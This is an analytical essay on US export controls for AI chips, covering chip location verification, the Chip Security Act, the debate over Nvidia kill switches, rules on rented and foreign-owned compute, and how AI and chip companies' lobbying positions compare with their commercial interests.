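Location verification works by timing a chip's reply to a trusted server. Each chip holds a secret digital key. The server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with the key and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and because no signal travels faster than light, the reply time gives the chip's maximum distance from the server.

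Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. It could be in a data centre in Malaysia, but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away. A reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, since a busy network can delay the reply from a nearby chip, so the server can repeat the test and keep the fastest time. A smuggler could also disconnect the chip, which would look suspicious but would not reveal its location. Or they could extract the chip's key and use it to answer from another machine in Singapore. The test also doesn't identify who is using the chip, so if Megaspeed rented chips in Malaysia to Alibaba, the chips would still pass.

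The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would make some form of location verification compulsory. Under the original version, sellers would have to include it in advanced chips before exporting them, starting 180 days after the bill became law. They would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been moved from its authorised location or tampered with. The Commerce and Defense departments would study additional security features, which the government could later require.

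Senator Tim Scott agreed to include this bill and two other measures in the annual defence bill, but Techkoll's account of the negotiated text lists GAIN AI instead of this bill.

### Nvidia's case against kill switches

In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued that its chips should not have kill switches, which let someone disable a chip remotely, or backdoors, which give hidden access to it. His main point was that criminals and hostile governments will look for any secret way in and can use what they find. Nvidia's chips run hospital scanners and financial systems, so an attacker who gained control of a kill switch could disable many of them at once. A flaw built into the hardware may also be impossible to repair.

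He cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993. It gave officials a way to read users' messages, but a researcher soon found how to defeat that access, and the government abandoned the plan.

Nvidia also had a commercial reason to reject such features. A week before Reber's post, China's internet regulator had summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in the H20. Customers in other countries might hesitate to buy chips that the US government could turn off, especially after the June 2026 order that cut off their access to Anthropic's models.

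Supporters of the bill reply that checking a chip's location doesn't require the power to shut it down. A chip can sign a random number for a server without giving the server control over the chip's calculations. This answers most of Reber's objection, though the study of further security features gives Nvidia some reason to fear that a shutdown requirement would come later. Reber distinguished hardware kill switches from optional software for finding or wiping a lost phone, which he accepted because the owner controls it.

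Nvidia has since built something closer to that. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had developed software to estimate a chip's location from delays in its communication with Nvidia's servers. Customers could choose whether to install it. Huang told senators that Nvidia had deployed a tool called Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling".

An optional tool can show an honest company that some of its chips are missing, but a smuggler won't install it. Nvidia could partly address this by requiring the software as a condition of sale or technical support. The software also weakens Nvidia's earlier position, reported by Reuters in May 2025, that it could not track products after selling them. According to Bot Mutiny, Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who supports tracking, says Nvidia told him privately that it could track them.

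### Foreign subsidiaries and rented chips

Many Chinese companies could buy chips without smugglers, through subsidiaries abroad, because of confusion over the export rules. The licence requirement for companies with Chinese headquarters took effect on 17 November 2023, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (Wise, 2026). But the Diffusion Rule had rewritten parts of the regulations, and when the Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, companies could no longer be sure which older requirements still applied.

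*Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials feared companies such as Alibaba had been able to buy Blackwell servers this way in most countries outside China. BIS announced on 31 May 2026 that it would enforce the requirement. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, BIS did not make data centres stop using chips they already had, and nobody knew how many had been exported over the previous year.

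On 16 November 2026, four days after Huang's resignation, the government filed a broader rule. Its main measures are:

- Anyone supplying advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo.
- Exporters need a licence to send such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the exporter reports the shipment.

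Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million points on the performance score that BIS already uses. That is about 750 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 16,000), or 300 of Nvidia's GB300s. BIS adds up the chips in linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a cluster across several buildings.

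The first measure also covers chips that are already abroad. A data centre that was serving Chinese companies above the threshold before the rule took effect on 19 November has until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or risk future export restrictions. BIS will consider applications case by case, so the rule does not automatically end these rentals.

Commercial recommendation systems are exempt, so ByteDance could rent chips to choose videos for TikTok users. To train a large chatbot on them, it would need a supplier with a licence. The same chips can do both jobs, so the operator will need to know who owns its customer and what the customer is running.

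The licence requirement for the five countries closes the route that Megaspeed allegedly used, at least for exporters that obey the law. A supplier would need approval to ship to Megaspeed even if Megaspeed really were an independent Singapore company. American cloud companies are exempt, although the rule on rentals still applies to them. The exemption gives them an advantage over local competitors, which must wait for a licence before they can expand.

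Ang (2026) reports in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* that Singapore was discussing the rule with American officials. Its government said it did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to evade other countries' laws. BIS can extend the requirement to other countries, and says that governments that tolerate evasion could face further restrictions.

Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about past rentals to Chinese companies "contestable". If a court agreed with BIS that some of those rentals were already illegal, Megaspeed and other cloud companies could be liable for business they had thought was lawful.

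Nvidia had begun restricting such business itself. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, reported on 7 November that Nvidia was telling foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. For example, a company earning $40 million from other customers and $60 million from Chinese ones would have to cut its Chinese sales to about $38 million or earn about $22 million more elsewhere.

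Nvidia's limit, unlike the government's, depends on the cloud provider's size. A provider with $1 billion in revenue could earn $490 million from Chinese customers and stay within Nvidia's limit. At $2 an hour to rent an H100, that would pay for about 28,000 chips running all year, or 37 times the government's threshold.

### Who has to check

Nvidia mostly sells to companies that build servers, which then sell to cloud providers and other customers. Caro argues that Nvidia's business never required it to know where the chips ended up. The company earned money from diverted chips as it did from any others. Its sales figures by billing location are little help to investigators. In the year to January 2025, customers billed in Singapore provided 18% of revenue, but shipments to Singapore accounted for less than 2%.

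Huang told senators that Nvidia had created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and that its board had formed a committee on national security and export controls. Lawmakers said that in a closed House interview the same week, on 1 December, Huang described the general counsel, Tim Teter, as responsible for export compliance. Teter told them the next day that he was not in charge of it.

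In his statement, Huang also argued that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and asked for a partnership with the government. He has a point, since Nvidia can't search a reseller's warehouse or subpoena a shell company's bank records. But Nvidia can require resellers to report where they deliver, refuse to certify a cloud provider until it knows who owns it, and warn other suppliers when it stops selling to a customer.

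McGuire sees the Megaspeed case as a "massive compliance failure" at Nvidia, whatever its executives knew, and as a warning about leaving enforcement to private companies. The November rule nevertheless gives companies more enforcement work by requiring exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. That gives prosecutors more companies to hold responsible when chips go missing, but much of the evidence about who owns a company like Megaspeed will still come from the company itself.

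## Company positions set against company interests

Most companies in these disputes have taken positions that help their own business. Nvidia, for example, had a commercial reason to doubt reports of chip smuggling, and Anthropic had one to publicise them. A company's revenue predicts fairly well which side it takes on chips, but less well whether it speaks up at all or what it says about Chinese open-weight models.

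### Who took which side

The table shows each company's position on tighter restrictions. "Silent" means that the company has no known public position of its own.

| Company | Diffusion Rule | Limits on chip sales to China | GAIN AI | Overwatch and MATCH | June 2026 limits on American models | Limits on open models | What revenue alone would predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Against | Against | Against | Mixed | Silent | Against | Against all |
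| AMD | Silent | Against | Silent | Silent | Silent | Against | Against all |
| Microsoft | Mixed | Silent | For | Silent | Silent | Against | For GAIN; against limits on data centres abroad and on models it hosts |
| Amazon | Silent | Silent | For, in private | Silent | Silent | Against | Same as Microsoft |
| Oracle | Against | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Same as Microsoft |
| Google | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Against | Mixed |
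| Meta | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Against | For GAIN; against limits on open models |
| OpenAI | Mixed | For | Silent | Silent | Against | Against | For limits on China; against limits on its own models and data centres |
| Anthropic | For | For | For | For | Against | Mixed | For limits on China; against limits on its own models |
| ASML | Silent | Silent | Silent | Against | Silent | Silent | Against MATCH |

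Companies were silent in 34 of the 60 entries. Some had little at stake, as ASML did with GAIN. Others may have preferred to lobby privately. The trade group that led the letter against MATCH represents Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, so a member could benefit from the letter without defending it. AMD has said little in public about tracking chips, but it lobbied on the Chip Security Act in the third quarter of 2025. It raised its total lobbying spending from $1.1 million to $1.5 million that quarter, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025).

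The clearest mismatches between company positions and company interests are on open models. OpenAI signed the July letter, and Amodei opposed a ban that would have hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

A match between a company's position and its interests is weaker evidence that the interests explain the position than it looks, because a large company has several interests and a critic can pick whichever one fits. Microsoft's support for the GAIN AI Act fits its interest in getting chips first. If it had opposed the bill, critics could have said it was protecting its relationship with Nvidia.

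Political scientists have found similar splits in trade policy. Using American lobbying reports, In Song Kim found in *Political Cleavages within Industry* (2017) that productive exporters were more likely to lobby for lower tariffs, especially when their products were hard to substitute. Nvidia is that kind of exporter, but export controls can also benefit its domestic customers, such as Microsoft, by stopping a foreign rival from buying its chips.

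### Positions that cost money

Anthropic gave up sales when it barred Chinese-owned customers. In written testimony to senators in December 2025, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, said that no other frontier developer had done this (Chhabra, 2025). The rule also makes Claude harder to imitate, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic acted on principle or for strategic reasons.

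Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a clearer example of a company taking a position against its commercial interests. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude in autonomous lethal weapons and mass surveillance, and lost a reported $200 million contract, according to Crypto News Australia's *Anthropic Launches “AnthroPAC,” Escalating Its Role in US AI Politics*. The refusal did not weaken a Chinese competitor. But it concerned how customers use a model, so it is only indirect evidence of the company's motives on export controls.

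Amazon's part in the June 2026 order is harder to explain by revenue. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic, had committed up to $25 billion more, and owed more than half of its record profits in the previous quarter to Anthropic. Media reports cited by Fortune say that Amazon took its researchers' findings about Fable 5 to the White House, and that the export control followed. Amazon may have wanted only to report a security flaw, since nothing public shows that it asked for an order that would take one of its own products off sale.

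Anthropic's warnings may also have cost it money. The Financial Times found that statements by Anthropic and Amodei in 2026 used 5 words about risk, regulation or restrictions per 1,000, compared with 0.6 in statements by OpenAI and Altman. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reports that critics accuse Anthropic of helping to trigger the June order with these warnings. Even if the warnings were marketing, Anthropic could not have known the cost beforehand.

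A company can endorse a principle in public while lobbying against a law that would enforce it. In May 2025, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said that "Export control was a failure" (Dyos, 2025, *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*). That December, he told reporters that Nvidia supported export control and that American companies should have "the best and the most and first" (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia was then lobbying against the GAIN AI Act, which would have made "first" a legal duty.

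### When the business changes

Meta favoured open models while it was giving Llama away, then kept its strongest models closed once it had a product to sell. Nvidia's opposition to a Blackwell ban seems to have softened after it stopped counting on Chinese revenue. Commercial interests could explain both changes, but circumstances had also changed by 2026. Meta had more capable models to worry about, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang was answering questions about smuggling that he had once dismissed.

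Anthropic's position has been steadier. Amodei proposed keeping chips from adversaries in October 2024, three months before DeepSeek's R1 made cheap Chinese models a commercial threat. In March 2025 Anthropic asked the Trump administration to "close this loophole" by controlling the H20, according to Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls* (2025). But chip controls have suited Anthropic's business throughout, so it has never had to support them against its own interests.

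### Suppliers that are also investors

These companies also own parts of one another. In September 2025, Nvidia announced that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. The plan did not go ahead in that form, and Nvidia instead invested $30 billion in OpenAI's February 2026 funding round. In November 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft, twice the combined maximum of the two investments.

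Deals in which a supplier pays for its customers' purchases have drawn criticism. Nvidia spent more than $70 billion in cash on corporate deals in the financial year to January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026). Its purchases of shares and other securities in private companies rose from $1.5 billion to $17.5 billion.

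Anthropic's position did not visibly soften after the November announcement of Nvidia's investment. Two weeks later, Chhabra told senators that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was "the single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Amodei made his comparison with nuclear weapons the following month. Anthropic also uses chips from Google and Amazon, which limits Nvidia's power over it.

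OpenAI's record is less clear. In March 2025 it suggested extending controls to chips like the H20. It has no known position of its own on GAIN, Overwatch or MATCH, and the main debates over all three came after Nvidia announced in September that it planned to invest in OpenAI. The timing is consistent with OpenAI not wanting to offend an investor. But OpenAI already depended on Nvidia's chips in March, so dependence alone can't explain the change. It may also have cared more about other issues, such as copyright and energy.

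### Lobbying and elections

American companies have to report what they spend on federal lobbying. The figures here come mostly from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, which cites Bloomberg, for 2025, and from Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of Financial Times reporting, for early 2026. Nvidia's 2026 figure is the sum of $1.29 million for the first quarter, from its own filing (Nvidia (2026)), and $1.25 million for the second, from The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*.

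| Company | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million | – |
| Amazon | $17.9 million | – |
| Google | $13.1 million | About $6.5 million |
| Microsoft | $9.4 million | About $5 million |
| Nvidia | $4.9 million | $2.5 million |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | $3.5 million |
| OpenAI | – | $2.2 million |

Nvidia's lobbying spending in 2025 was seven times its 2024 level, and the increase coincided with the H20 ban and the fight over GAIN. Senator Jim Banks's claim that Nvidia spent $5 million to defeat GAIN is probably too high, because the company reported spending $4.9 million on all issues that year. Both sums are tiny compared with Nvidia's revenue, which was $215.9 billion in the financial year to January 2026.

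Lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia kept rising in the third quarter of 2026, reaching a combined total of about $7.5 million, up 23% from the second quarter, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. POGO, a watchdog group, seems to count more spending than the other sources do. Its figures imply about $6.1 million for the second quarter, while theirs add up to $4.4 million.

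The lobbying filings list subjects but don't show what position a company took or how much it spent on each. Nvidia's filing lists the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and a bill on remote access. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter lists the first two bills and the MATCH Act, along with distillation, child safety and health care. It also lists the Diffusion Rule, which the administration had abandoned a year earlier. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that export controls were among the company's main lobbying subjects that quarter.

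AI developers and a few wealthy individuals gave over $180 million to political groups linked to the industry before the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). One such group, Leading the Future, planned to spend $125 million on candidates who wanted lighter regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, which backed candidates who favoured safety rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026).

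The two groups fought mainly over domestic regulation. Crypto News Australia's report on AnthroPAC, Anthropic's political action committee, lists "targeted export controls on AI chips" among the company's priorities, but this is weak evidence that export controls influenced the spending. The spending totals don't show that any candidate got money because of a position on chips.

### What companies tell investors

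A company that sells shares to the public must describe the main risks to its business, and investors can sue if it misleads them. This encourages companies to list every danger and gives them little reason to mention a policy's benefits.

In its annual reports, Nvidia has recorded the charge for unsold H20s and warned that controls encourage foreign governments to steer customers towards its competitors, much as Huang argues in public. What it tells investors and what it says publicly differ more on open models. Nvidia tells investors that open models running on competitors' platforms could reduce demand for its products, but in the July letter it presented open models as a source of American strength. Both can be true if the models run on Nvidia's chips, a condition the company did not mention in the letter.

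Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026. According to Zhou's *The China Clause* (2026), the company tells investors in the filing that American restrictions have already changed how the world's chips are allocated, and that further changes could affect the terms and price of its computing power. In public, it presents tighter controls as a way to protect America's lead.

The filing doesn't specify whether export controls would raise or lower the price of computing power. Controls that keep Chinese buyers out of the market should, if anything, leave more chips for Anthropic. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. If controls lowered the cost of those commitments by 1%, Anthropic would save about $8 billion, many times what it lost by turning away Chinese-owned customers. Long-term contracts may fix much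 of the price, so the actual saving could be far smaller.

Anthropic also warns that the government could repeat the June order, extend it to other models or keep it in place for longer. It admits that its export compliance has not always worked and that it has reported violations to the authorities. The admission is awkward for a company that wants stricter enforcement against chip sellers, though regulators want companies to report their own violations.

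The filing also warns that stricter AI regulation in the West could let competitors in less regulated places move faster, which is close to an argument that Anthropic's opponents use. Amodei supports such regulation anyway, and sees chip controls as a way to make the delay tolerable. Anthropic also tells investors that its safety views could bring "political backlash" or "disproportionate regulatory action", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. It lists "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" as well, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Repeating a public warning in a filing is weak evidence of sincerity, because a company faces more legal danger from leaving a risk out than from overstating one.

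### The language of a race

Companies that favor opposite policies all say that America is in a race with China. Anthropic concludes that Washington should keep chips from China, while Nvidia concludes that it should allow their sale. OpenAI has used the race to argue for looser copyright rules. Invoking the race makes each request sound urgent but gives a government little help in choosing a policy.

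Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of a race for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he writes that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the stronger versions of the story come almost entirely from the West. Many people who promote the story stand to gain from investment or permissive rules. He thinks the real race to build human-level AI is mainly among American companies.

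*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how this language affects domestic law. At the May 2025 Senate hearing, the Republican Ted Cruz said that America had to beat China, the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China", and Altman asked for regulation "that does not slow us down". Once both parties accept the goal of beating China, a company can present almost any rule as an obstacle to it.

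Governments have not always acted as if they believed in such a race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds less secrecy and weaker technology controls than in the nuclear arms race, and refers to the US government's repeated loosening of export controls. The US would probably not have licensed hundreds of thousands of H200 chips for China in return for a 25% payment if it thought its survival depended on AI.

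But Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument doesn't settle whether to sell chips to China. China could gain military power from AI without trying to win a race to human-level AI, and chip controls might still limit that power. His criticism applies best to company requests that have little to do with China, such as OpenAI's request on copyright.

### Whether an interested party can be right

Critics accuse American developers of using warnings about China to protect themselves from cheaper competitors. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, notes that the big American developers are warning about China just as Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial advantage. If the US government made those models harder to use, customers like Airbnb might have to pay more for American ones.

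The economist Bruce Yandle described a similar pattern in 1983. Baptists wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers wanted the same ban because it removed their legal competition. Politicians could give the bootleggers what they wanted and cite the Baptists' moral reasons for doing so. A single AI company can have both kinds of supporter, with employees who fear a Chinese lead and shareholders who would profit from less competition. Chhabra, for instance, worked on technology policy in the Biden White House before he joined Anthropic, so his views on chips may well predate his financial interest in the issue.

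The usual reply is that a self-interested argument can still be sound. A company's interest in a claim is a reason to check it, and some claims are easier to check than others. US government testers measured how often DeepSeek's R1 complied with malicious requests, so readers don't have to rely on Anthropic's account. Anthropic's claim about the number of distillation attempts on its own service deserves more caution, because only Anthropic can count them. Nvidia's statements about where its chips end up deserve the same caution.

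Independent research on whether denying chips to China works gives both sides some support. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that Chinese developers adapted to the controls with more efficient models, better software and chips that complied with American rules. Nvidia's Jensen Huang can cite this as evidence that controls push rivals to become more efficient. Anthropic's Dario Amodei can answer that DeepSeek adapted by using the H800, an American chip that Washington banned too late.

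To separate a company's convictions from its interests, we would need cases where the two conflict. If Washington and Beijing both allowed Anthropic to sell Claude in China and it refused, the refusal would be stronger evidence of conviction than its support for limits on Nvidia's chip exports. Huang would face a similar test if chips were scarce, Chinese buyers offered more than American buyers, and no law determined whom he had to serve first.

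Companies could also say in advance what would change their minds. Huang has not named a level of Huawei output that would show the controls were working, and Amodei has not named a date after which he would reconsider the risk of speeding up China's chip industry if powerful AI had not arrived.

Private records are useful because people often write more frankly when they don't expect a public audience. Amodei's leaked memo on Gulf money, for example, is more candid than most corporate statements. Lawmakers investigating Megaspeed could likewise look at what Nvidia employees wrote to one another about smuggling before Huang said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of it.
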